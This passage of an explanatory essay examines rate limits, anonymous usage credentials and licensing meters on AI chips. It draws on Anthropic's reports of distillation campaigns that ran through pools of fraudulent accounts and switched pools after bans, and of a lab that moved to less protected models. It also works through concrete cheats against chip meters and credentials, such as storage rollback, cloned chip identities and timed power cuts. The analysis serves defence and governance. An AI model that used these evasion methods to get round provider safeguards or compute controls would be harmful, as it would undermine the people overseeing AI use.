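|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | 45 days | about 26 a day |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 a day |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 a day |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 a day |

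A bucket that refills at one request a second allows more than 86,000 requests a day, about a hundred times the highest average in the table. A provider could hardly have stopped these campaigns by tightening the limit on each account, even though some accounts must have been busier than average and exchanges vary widely in length. A cap of 86 requests a day would have reduced Alibaba's peak by nine tenths, but it would also have cut off many programmers who use Claude through automated tools. Alibaba could have made up the difference by using ten times as many accounts.

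Banning accounts had limited success too. Anthropic writes that Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 and used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who ran them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Some of the copying didn't require an account. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' requests. Request limits can't restrain a buyer like this, because the buyer sends no requests and each of the logged users may have stayed well within their quota.

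### Charging the key, the organisation, the card or the person

A provider can make extra accounts less useful by choosing a limit key that is harder to multiply.

| Limit key | How a customer gets another allowance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Creates another key in the same account | Takes a few seconds |
| Organisation's account | Signs up again with a new email address | Email addresses are nearly free |
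| Payment method | Uses another card | Virtual and stolen cards |
| Verified person | Uses another person's identity | False documents, or people who sell their access |

A limit on each API key mainly helps the customer. A company can give each of its programs a separate key, so that a fault in one can't use up the allowance of the rest. To limit the company itself, the provider has to count usage on all the company's keys toward one account limit.

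Payment cards are a stronger key for rate limits because each new one takes some effort or money to get. They also help a provider link accounts, as they did in DeepSeek's case. But customers can avoid reusing a card by using virtual ones, as in Alibaba's first pool. A shared card also doesn't prove fraud, since several teams in a company may pay with the same one.

A new identity is worth getting if it brings in more than it costs. Suppose a free trial is worth five dollars and a new card number costs ten cents. Someone could profit by opening thousands of trials. If each trial required a verified person, and borrowing one cost fifty dollars, they would lose money. A laboratory that wants to train a competing model may consider fifty dollars cheap, so the same check could stop trial abuse without stopping distillation.

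Providers can also infer that accounts belong together. Anthropic says that it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time. If it linked all of a customer's 1,000 accounts and charged them to one bucket, he would be back to B + rT. If it missed a tenth of them, he would have 100 separate buckets as well as the shared one, or

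101(B + rT).

That is still about a tenth of what he had before.

### Flagged requests, identity checks and restricted models

Providers also have reason to count the requests that their safety systems flag as possible misuse, because repeated attempts raise the chance that one will get past a model's refusals. One flagged request is weak evidence, since a nurse asking about overdoses or a student asking about computer viruses might trigger a filter by accident. Fifty from the same account in a day are much more suspicious. A provider that keeps a count for each account can notice this pattern and warn, slow down or ban the customer before an attempt succeeds.

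Extra accounts weaken this count just as they weaken a quota. If someone spreads 1,000 flagged requests evenly over 1,000 accounts, each account has only one on record. The provider therefore has to link accounts here too. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans the accounts involved when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign.

Anthropic's 2026 measures combine such counts with identity checks, but the company doesn't describe checking every customer. Its systems can require proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and it bans accounts that don't provide that proof. In February it strengthened checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security research, the types people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Checking selectively spares most customers from submitting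 documents, but an account that shows no warning signs may never be checked.

Anthropic restricts access to its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, to a small group of approved customers. This makes a quota for each customer much more effective, because nobody can get a second allowance just by signing up again. Anthropic reports seeing no distillation attempts against either model, which is consistent with the restriction working, though it may have missed some.

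Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has extra safeguards on tasks that could help someone break into computers. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's abilities on these tasks and gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. They then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. A restriction on one model may therefore push people to the next best one, including a competitor's.

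### Privacy, exclusion and mistakes

An identity check lets the provider connect a person's name with everything he asks the model. Those requests may include medical worries, legal problems or a company's unpublished plans. The methods that catch fraudulent accounts can also identify people without a document, since Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers from request metadata. A provider could delete identity documents after checking them and keep only a record that the person passed, but the account would still link his requests to one another. Cryptographic schemes would avoid that by letting a customer prove he has quota left without revealing who he is.

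Some honest people can't pass the checks. They may lack an accepted identity document or payment card, or may live in a country the provider doesn't serve. Restricting access to models with strong hacking abilities also affects defenders. An independent researcher who finds faults in software may have a good reason to use such a model but may find it harder to prove than an employee of a large security company would.

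A person who passes an identity check can then sell or lend the account, so the check establishes who opened it but not who is using it a month later. Stolen API keys cause a similar problem. Anthropic describes attackers who used another organisation's stolen key for about three weeks, including to attack further targets. Their requests counted against that organisation, and banning its account would have cut off both the attackers and the victim.

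Linking accounts can also mistakenly group honest customers who behave alike. Thousands of people may use the same coding tool, which sends nearly identical instructions with every request, and employees of one company may share a network address and a card. A legitimate intermediary such as GitLab passes on requests from many strangers, as a proxy service does. TechInformed quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, as saying that the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry".

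Even a good detector will block many honest customers if most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged accounts will be honest. These rates are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish its own when it describes its defences against distillation.

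The provider can reduce the harm by asking a flagged customer for more evidence before banning him, as Anthropic's identity checks allow. It could also lower his quota while someone reviews the case. A business whose product depends on the model may still lose a day's work to a mistake, so it needs a quick way to reach a person who can correct the mistake.

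## Anonymous credentials that let the customer carry the counter

An anonymous credential lets a customer prove that he has quota left without revealing who he is. He keeps the credential in a *wallet*, a program on his device that also tracks how many uses he has left. He is the limited party, and he can edit, copy or restore anything in the wallet.

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that lets each user authenticate anonymously up to n times per period. One aim was to let cars report dangerous roads. A report that identified the car would reveal where its owner had been, but if reports were anonymous and unlimited, one hijacked sensor could flood the service with false ones.

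An *issuer*, who knows who the user is, signs two secret numbers, the user's key and a random seed, without learning either. To spend token number i in a period, the user sends a *verifier* three things:

- A serial number, computed from the seed, the period and i.
- A tag that combines the user's public key with another number computed from the seed, and with a random challenge from the verifier.
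- A *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier that both values are correct, that i is within the limit and that the issuer signed the secrets, and reveals nothing else.

Without the seed, the serial numbers and tags look random, so even an issuer and verifier working together can't connect them to a person or to each other. But each seed gives only n serial numbers per period, so someone who spends n + 1 tokens in one period has to repeat one. The verifier notices the repeat and can use the two tags to calculate the user's public key, which identifies him.

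To spend a token, the user had to compute 35 exponentiations, the slow step in this kind of cryptography, or 13 if the limit was one token per period. An earlier scheme, which allowed only one token per period, needed about 1,400 exponentiations to reduce a cheater's chance of success to one in a million.

### The rate-limiting nullifier

A newer method, the *rate-limiting nullifier*, detects repeats using the equation of a straight line. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Crapis and Buterin, uses it for anonymous payments to AI companies.

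The user has a secret number, a0. For each permitted use, or slot, he derives a second number, a1, by hashing a0 together with the slot number. He hashes his message to get x, and sends x along with

y = a0 + a1x.

He adds a zero-knowledge proof that he computed these values correctly from a registered secret and that the slot is within his limit. He also sends a *nullifier*, a hash of a1 that is the same every time he uses that slot. The verifier records the nullifier to detect reuse of the slot.

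Real systems use enormous numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. Suppose a0 is 7 and a1 is 5. A message with x = 3 gives y = 22, so the verifier sees the point (3, 22). That point alone doesn't reveal a0, because every possible a0 has an a1 that fits. For example, a0 = 10 and a1 = 4 give the same point.

If the user sends a second message in the same slot, with x = 10, the verifier also sees (10, 57). Two points determine a line:

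a1 = (57 − 22)/(10 − 3) = 35/7 = 5

a0 = 22 − 5 × 3 = 7.

Anyone who has both requests can compute the user's secret. Requests in different slots don't reveal it, because each slot has its own a1. Resending exactly the same message gives the same point, so a customer whose connection drops can safely retry. With a secret this small, an attacker could try all 97 values and compare the hashes, so a real a0 must be too long to guess.

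### Copied wallets and old backups

Suppose a customer has 100 slots a day, uses 60, and then restores a copy of his wallet from that morning. The wallet again shows 100 unused slots, but they are the same slots as before. If he sends a new message in slot 1, the verifier finds that slot's nullifier in its record, refuses the request, and can calculate his secret.

Copying the wallet to ten computers doesn't help either, because all ten copies generate the same 100 nullifiers, whereas each isolated copy of a Signal enclave would have allowed its own set of guesses. The customer can edit the wallet to show slot 101, but he can't produce a valid proof for it.

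The customer can hold a count because the verifier doesn't rely on it. The wallet uses its count to choose the next slot, while the verifier enforces the limit by checking the record of spent slots. That record needs protection against rollback, but the wallet doesn't.

Rollback can also harm an honest customer. If he restores his phone from a backup, the wallet may accidentally reuse a slot and expose his secret. Camenisch and colleagues address this with "glitch protection", which lets the verifier recognise a reused token but not identify the user until he has exceeded a set number of repeats. The extra work and storage grow with the number of repeats allowed.

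The wallet and the verifier also have to agree on the time. If a dishonest verifier got a wallet to accept yesterday's date, the wallet could reuse yesterday's first token and reveal its owner's identity. Camenisch and colleagues acknowledge that cheating verifiers might exploit disagreements about time, and suggest avoiding the moments when the period changes.

### Two verifiers with separate records

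Suppose servers A and B each keep their own list of spent slots. The customer sends 100 requests to A, restores his wallet, and sends 100 different requests to B. Neither server has seen any of the nullifiers before, so he gets 200 answers. With v servers he would get 100v.

If A and B compare their lists that night, they find the same 100 nullifiers on both, and any one of them is enough to calculate his secret, but by then he already has the answers. To block the extra requests, the servers have to check and update a shared record in a single step before they answer. In Camenisch and colleagues' system, each verifier submits tokens to a common database after accepting them, which lets the servers identify a cheat later but doesn't by itself stop him.

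Punishing a cheat afterwards is easier for servers that can't always reach each other, but the penalty has to exceed his gain. If 100 requests are worth a dollar and there are 50 servers, he can gain $49 in a day, so losing a $20 deposit won't deter him. Exposing his secret achieves nothing unless it leads to a deposit, a name or a credential that somebody can cancel.

Servers can avoid sharing a record if each slot is valid at only one server. The customer then gets a separate allowance at each one. This suits websites that only want to limit their own traffic, but it doesn't cap the customer's total use across servers.

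### Rate limits for bots and agents

Some companies already use a simpler system called Privacy Pass. An issuer gives each user a batch of tokens, which it signs without seeing, and a website accepts each token once.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains why AI agents make such limits more useful. Agents on one platform share a small range of network addresses and run the same software, so a website that blocks an attack from the platform may also block all of the platform's honest users. Cloudflare suggests that the platform limit how many tokens each user can get, say to 100 an hour. The platform has a reason to enforce this limit strictly, because the issuer could otherwise stop trusting it.

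Single-use tokens have drawbacks for rate limiting. With the most widely used method, issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of data. A user can't safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could link the visits. Nobody can cancel an individual user's tokens once they have been issued, so an attacker can keep making requests until his tokens run out.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, have worked on two replacements. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify ARC, in which each credential can be used up to N times. The client numbers its uses and proves that each number is within the limit without revealing it. Reusing a number at the same website produces the same tag, so the website can refuse the request. The matching tags link the two requests but don't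 expose the client's secret, so ARC can block reuse but has no built-in way to punish it. Under the specification, servers are responsible for enforcing the limit.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), described in *ACT Update* (Schlesinger, 2026), hold a hidden balance instead. The client proves that the balance covers the request, and the issuer returns a new credential with the remaining balance. The old credential becomes useless, so the client gains nothing by restoring it. The issuer can also cut off a client by declining to return a new credential. But the client must wait for each new credential before making its next request, whereas ARC allows simultaneous requests.

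The table gives the cost of 1,000 requests, calculated from Cloudflare's measurements. The second row uses oblivious pseudorandom functions, as Signal's SVR3 did.

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens, blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | about 810 KB |
| Single-use tokens, oblivious function, issued in a batch | 99 ms | 57 ms | about 160 KB |
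| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | about 290 KB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | about 2 MB |

The newer credentials take much less work to issue, but the server does more work at every use. The ARC figures are probably too low for the 2026 version, because Cloudflare measured a version that didn't yet include the proof that the hidden number is within the limit. Adding less than two milliseconds and two kilobytes to each request hardly matters when a language model takes seconds to answer, but it matters more to a website that serves millions of small pages.

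Both schemes also require the issuer and the website to share a private key. A credential issued by Cloudflare would therefore work only at websites that use Cloudflare. Versions without this restriction are possible but would be less efficient.

### Why the IETF stopped work on ARC

The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025, according to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group abandoned the scheme on 22 July 2026 because it couldn't find an attractive version that would keep requests unlinkable against a quantum computer, according to the document history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026).

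Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains the weakness. ARC computes each tag as

t = (k + nonce)⁻¹ H(ctx),

where k is the client's secret, the nonce is the number of the use, and H(ctx) is a public value for the website or other context. A quantum computer could work backwards from t to k + nonce. If the limit is 1,000, two requests from the same client would give results less than 1,000 apart, while those of different clients would almost certainly be much further apart. Someone could therefore save requests today and link them once such a computer exists.

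Patton describes a fix that computes the tags from a random polynomial, but the computation grows in proportion to N, which makes it impractical for high limits. ACT's requests would remain unlinkable even to a quantum attacker, though such an attacker could forge new credentials. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) proposes adding ACT to Privacy Pass, but the working group had not adopted the draft by August.

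The systems in use today are based on Privacy Pass tokens. Mozilla (2026) lists Apple's Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute, an address-hiding feature in Chrome, and Kagi's private search. Cloudflare published only a demonstration of Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), in which an agent gets three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizzeria's menu. According to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT for limiting AI agents.

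### Anonymous payment for AI requests

Crapis and Buterin want a customer to pay once and then make many requests that the provider can't connect to him or to each other. He deposits money in a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that holds and pays out funds under fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of his secret to a public list, and each request includes a proof that his hash is somewhere on the list. If he uses the same slot for two different requests, his secret can be calculated from them, and anyone who does so can take the deposit.

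As with an ordinary quota, the provider charges each request a maximum price, C, in advance and refunds whatever the answer didn't use. Here the refund is a signed message that the customer keeps in his wallet. If the deposit is D and the refunds so far add up to R, the customer can use slot i, counting from 0, only if

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R.

For example, a $100 deposit covers 500 requests at a maximum of 20 cents each. If the actual cost of every request is 5 cents, the customer gets 15 cents back each time and can make 1,997 requests. The remaining 15 cents is less than the 20 cents needed to make another.

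In the basic version, the wallet must prove that every refund is genuine, so the proofs grow as refunds accumulate. An alternative keeps a single encrypted total, which the provider updates without learning the amount. A former Hugging Face engineer who posts as omarespejel pointed out that the provider could recognise the encrypted total it had signed after the previous request. He published a simulation in which the provider linked all of a user's requests this way. Crapis and Buterin changed the design so that the wallet disguises the total each time, but their revised version no longer supports simultaneous requests.

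Omarespejel would prefer to drop refunds and charge fixed prices for a few sizes of answer, because the size of a refund helps to tell customers apart and an anonymous customer can't dispute a false bill without identifying himself. He estimated that unused allowances would add 20–40% to the cost. In the later discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, another participant estimated that the extra cost for his own use would be about a hundredfold, because he needed a budget of more than $5 for requests that cost about a cent on average. If his use is typical, fixed prices would be too wasteful for general-purpose models, though they might suit services whose requests are all similar.

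A more serious objection is that a customer could use the service, deliberately reuse a slot, and claim his own deposit before the provider collects its payment. One participant suggested delaying the payout so that the provider can file its claim first. Another questioned whether a rate-limiting tool is also a good way to pay. The same trick weakens the deposit as a penalty, since a cheat who expects to be caught can try to claim it first. Destroying part of the deposit would ensure that he loses something even if he succeeds.

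A developer has demonstrated most of the proposal on Zeko, another blockchain system, but left out the rate limiting and the penalty for reusing a slot. He said adding them would make the system more complicated and the proofs slower. *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) proposes nullifiers for a different purpose, limiting blockchain transactions when there is no fee to deter spam.

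### Who decides how many credentials a person gets

A person with m credentials that each allow n uses gets m × n uses, just as a customer can multiply a quota by opening fraudulent accounts. The cryptography can't prevent this because it hides which credentials belong to the same person, so the issuer has to limit how many each person gets.

Mozilla argues that every rate limit must depend on something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or particular hardware. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, depend on Apple devices. Mozilla objects that if websites widely required such tokens, people would need approved hardware and software to use the web.

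Mozilla's alternative, PACT, would let many organisations vouch for their users, as a VPN company might for its subscribers. A website's operator would learn that an organisation it trusts had vouched for a visitor, but not which one, since that would reveal something about the visitor. The operator would therefore have to give every newcomer the same allowance, set low enough for the least careful organisation it trusts. It also couldn't easily tell which organisation was vouching for bots, so Mozilla proposes collecting encrypted reports that reveal only the total abuse linked to each organisation. PACT is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs thorough security analysis.

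Crapis and Buterin's deposits avoid part of this problem, because a customer who opens a second deposit also pays for the requests made with it. One participant in the discussion argued that a provider paid for every request has little need to limit spam. But deposits, like identity checks, probably wouldn't stop distillation.

### Misuse by a customer nobody can identify

If requests are unlinkable, a provider can't count how many suspicious ones each customer sends, because fifty from one customer look the same as one each from fifty customers. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) acknowledges that a system with unlinkable requests can't support lists of banned users or audits of a bot's behaviour.

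A hidden balance is a partial remedy. The issuer could charge one credit for an ordinary request and ten for a suspicious one, so a customer with 100 credits would run out after ten suspicious requests, without the issuer learning that the same person had sent them all. This limits the damage, but it doesn't help an investigator find out who sent the requests or what else that person asked. It can also penalise an honest customer whose work often looks suspicious.

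Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit for breaches of the provider's rules, such as asking for help with building a weapon. The provider can destroy this deposit but can't keep it, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. Each penalty goes on a public record, where others can see how often the provider imposes one and any evidence it posts. Camenisch and colleagues' scheme can go further by tracing all of a cheat's tokens, but only after he exceeds his limit, so someone who stays within it can misuse every request and remain anonymous.

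The customer's privacy is also incomplete. One participant noted that the deposit is a public transaction, so if a new user appears minutes later, an observer can guess who that user is. Others argued that a person's prompts will eventually identify him, and that people who really want privacy will run a model on their own computer. Defenders replied that the best models need hardware few people can afford, and that partial privacy is still useful. Even if the provider links 80% of a customer's requests by their content and timing, the other 20% may concern something he would much rather keep separate.

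## AI chips that would meter their owner's use

Some researchers want AI chips to stop after a licensed amount of computing. The chip's owner would be the limited party, the chip's computing time would be the gated resource, and each chip would keep its own count. However, the owner controls the chip's power, network connection, storage and building, whereas a customer with an anonymous wallet still has to send requests to someone else's server. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, tried a simpler limit on its customers in 2021.

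### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The GeForce RTX 3060 was a $329 graphics card for gamers. Nvidia deliberately made it slow at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by having graphics cards compute huge numbers of hashes. Miners were buying cards in large numbers, and Nvidia wanted some left for gamers. The limiter detected mining and roughly halved its speed, without counting anything.

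Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* recalls Nvidia's assurance that the card's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing". The driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the card's built-in start-up code all had to complete a secure handshake. In March 2021, Nvidia released a test driver without the complete limiter (AnandTech, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Notebookcheck reported that this driver raised the card's mining speed from about 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that copies were all over the internet.

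The handshake couldn't prevent this, because the driver was genuine Nvidia software. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* reports a test in which one card computed 21.7 million hashes a second normally, 35 million with a driver and start-up code modified by outsiders, and over 41 million with Nvidia's development driver. Extra cards in the same computer stayed slow. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of Nvidia's limited cards.

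### Offline licensing

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed *offline licensing* in their report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Under this scheme, a chip works only while it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the scheme's three parts as the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

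Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, works out a version that a maker might add to existing chips by updating their *firmware*, the built-in software that controls a chip. A licence is a small file that names one chip, gives an allowance and carries a sequence number. The regulator signs it. The chip then does the following:

1. When it starts, it checks that its maker signed its firmware, and looks for a licence in its storage.
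2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the regulator's signature is valid, that the allowance makes sense, and that the sequence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the sequence number permanently, and then adds the allowance to its meter.
4. As it works, it subtracts from the meter. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, since the owner can request licences by email and copy them onto the chip. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licences ran out. If someone discovered that AI models had become dangerous, the regulator could also slow everybody down by no longer issuing licences.

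Petrie would meter clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already track them. Cycle counts measure running time rather than useful work. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, including arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to memory, and suggest that several meters together would be harder to fool.

### Getting two uses out of one licence

Suppose the chip has just used up licence 12. The simplest cheat is to give it licence 12 again. The signature is still valid, but the chip rejects the licence because its number must be higher than the last one used. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any number *lower* than the last one used. Read literally, that rule would allow the same licence to be reused for ever.

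The owner could instead copy the chip's storage while the recorded number is still 11, use licence 12, and restore the copy to use that licence again. Skorobogatov used this method on the iPhone 5c. Petrie proposes keeping the number in *eFuses*, tiny electrical links inside the chip that it can blow but not repair. Many chips already use them to record the oldest firmware they will accept.

Fuses are scarce, though, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. His sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. If each licence blows one fuse, a hundred fuses last about 19 months. To make them last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and a thief could then use a stolen chip for longer before it stopped.

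If the chip has no secure memory, it can generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign a reply. An old reply won't match a new request, so the owner gains nothing by restoring the storage to an earlier state. But the chip is then no longer fully offline, and if the regulator's server fails, a whole data centre could be unable to restart.

Cutting the power partway through doesn't help the owner either. The chip records the licence before it adds the allowance, so, as with the iPhone's lockbox, an interruption can make him lose an allowance but can't give him an extra one.

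Finally, the owner might copy one chip's identity onto a thousand others. Each would accept the same licence but count its use separately, so the owner would get a thousand allowances from one licence. The chip therefore needs an identity that its owner can't rewrite. If it also has to prove that identity to a distant server, it needs a private key that the owner can't read, because anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to impersonate the chip.

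### Charging in advance or in arrears

Petrie's meter is in ordinary memory, so turning off the chip erases whatever remains of the current licence. An owner whose power fails on the first day of an 18-day licence loses 17 days of computing. To avoid this, the chip would have to regularly save its remaining balance in memory that the owner can't change.

Take a chip that does 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can manage. In 30 days it does

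10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

Suppose the chip saves its balance of permitted operations once a minute and subtracts each minute's 6 × 10^16 operations only after performing them. An owner who saves his results and cuts the power at the 59th second keeps nearly all of that minute's work from being counted, and he can do this again after each restart. If saving and restarting take two minutes, he can get about a third of the chip's normal output indefinitely without reducing his balance.

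If the chip deducts in advance, it subtracts 6 × 10^16 from the owner's allowance and then works for a minute. If the power is cut during that minute, the owner loses up to that amount and gains nothing. An honest owner with one power cut a month would lose at most 0.002% of his allowance, so deducting in advance is the better rule.

Writing to the memory every minute takes 43,200 writes a month, so memory that endures 100,000 writes would wear out in 69 days. Writing less often solves this but leaves the owner somewhat worse off.

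| Balance saved | Writes in 30 days | Time to reach 100,000 writes | Most an owner loses in one power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 43,200 | 69 days | 0.002% of a month's allowance |
| Every hour | 720 | about 11 years | 0.14% |
| Every day | 30 | about 274 years | 3.3% |

Saving the usage count hourly seems about right for a chip that its owner will replace within a few years. It would be a bad choice for a chip that counted use only after it happened, because an owner who restarted the chip just before each hourly write would get about 97% of its output without having it counted.

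None of this limits the size of an AI model's training run, because each chip counts only its own operations. A US order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is about 38,600 months of work for the chip in this example, or three months for nearly 13,000 chips at full speed. A company with enough legally licensed chips could train a model of that size without any chip exceeding its allowance. To limit the total, the regulator would have to add up the licences it had issued to each company. Hidden owners and shell companies would make that difficult, much as fraudulent accounts do for AI providers.

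### Attacks on the rest of the machinery

An owner could replace the firmware that reads the count without changing the count itself. Chips guard against altered firmware by checking the maker's signature, and against old firmware by refusing anything below a minimum version. According to Petrie, Nvidia documents both protections on the H100, but not how much secure memory the chip has left for recording licences.

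These checks don't help if the maker signs firmware with a flaw in it. The maker can fix the flaw and raise the minimum version, but only on chips whose owners install the update. An owner whose chip already runs without valid licences can keep the flawed version indefinitely. Nvidia made this kind of mistake with its mining driver, and a licensing scheme would work only if the maker never made one that was easy to exploit.

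Petrie lists other weak points. An attacker might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signal, use the chip in a way that avoids the check, or disable the mechanism that stops the chip. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could write licences for every chip in the world, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. Owners might also hoard licences in case the supply stops. To discourage that, a regulator could issue new licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

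He argues that the attacks to worry about are those that work cheaply on thousands of chips. This is a good argument for small thieves, but it is weaker for governments. If modifying each chip took a technician a full day, 50 technicians could prepare 13,000 chips in about a year, and a government that wanted the computing power badly enough could afford to pay them.

### Sealing the chip in a box

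*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor, the *guarantee processor*. The guarantee processor would measure what the AI chip does, sign statements about it and, if configured to do so, enforce rules. The enclosures could also communicate, so that a rule might cover a job spread over many chips, such as a training run that no single chip's meter can limit.

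If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of every secret inside, including the signing key. The makers could also have the tamper response blow many fuses in the AI chip, permanently ruining the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building these parts into new chips, adding them to existing designs, and changing only firmware and software.

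A meter on an AI chip is hard to protect because the attacker may be the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from other people. They distinguish owners who would be very averse to getting caught, owners who would spend heavily on an attack but keep it secret, and owners who would spend heavily and not care who found out. A seal that only shows signs of tampering might be enough for the first group if inspectors visit, but it does nothing about the last group, who would keep inspectors out.

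They recommend overlapping sensors that can trigger one another, and parts that work only with the parts they were originally paired with. Varying the design between chips would also help, because an attack on one version might not work on the next. Owners replace AI chips after about three years, which helps defenders somewhat because attackers then have to start again. But the cheap attacks on server enclaves in 2025 show how quickly someone with physical access can defeat a protection that seemed sound in theory.

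*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours the idea, calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and suggests pursuing simpler licensing in parallel. That seems sensible, because the enclosure would have to stay sealed against governments for years while letting out the heat of a very hot chip.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on where chips are rather than how much they compute. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill required "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists that version's main provisions as location checks, a duty on chipmakers to report credible signs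 of diversion, and a government study of further safeguards. None of these provisions would meter use, though the study could lead to a meter.

By November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final text. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

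The Act doesn't specify a method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the best-known candidate, which measures delay. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives in ten milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area further.

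A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics permits. Delaying it doesn't help him much, since a regulator can treat a chip as suspect if it can't rule out that the chip is in China. The check is weaker when the regulator wants a more precise location and relies on typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum because data takes detours. O'Gara and colleagues note that a private cable or a satellite link could then make the chip look closer than it is. Stealing the chip's key would defeat the check completely.

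Location checks don't need a counter, because each challenge is new and uses nothing up, so the owner gains nothing by restoring the chip's storage to an earlier state. But a location check only shows where the chip is. Unless the chip also needs a licence to run, a smuggler can disconnect it from the internet and use it for as long as it lasts. A usage licence would eventually stop a smuggled chip, but the chip would work anywhere until its allowance ran out.

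Neither would catch a Chinese company that rents legally exported chips in a data centre abroad, because the chips are where they should be and their owner has licences for them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would let the US government regulate such rentals.

### Back doors and outages

Nvidia has objected strongly to any mechanism that could turn off its chips remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch or back door would permanently expose the chips to hackers and hostile governments and endanger the many systems that depend on them. He cited the Clipper chip, an American device of the 1990s that let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour more research on hardware controls, also discuss the Clipper chip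 and agree that privacy fears and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

Nvidia has since accepted location tracking. The Standard reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology. This doesn't necessarily contradict Reber's argument, because a chip that reports its location can keep working if the report fails.

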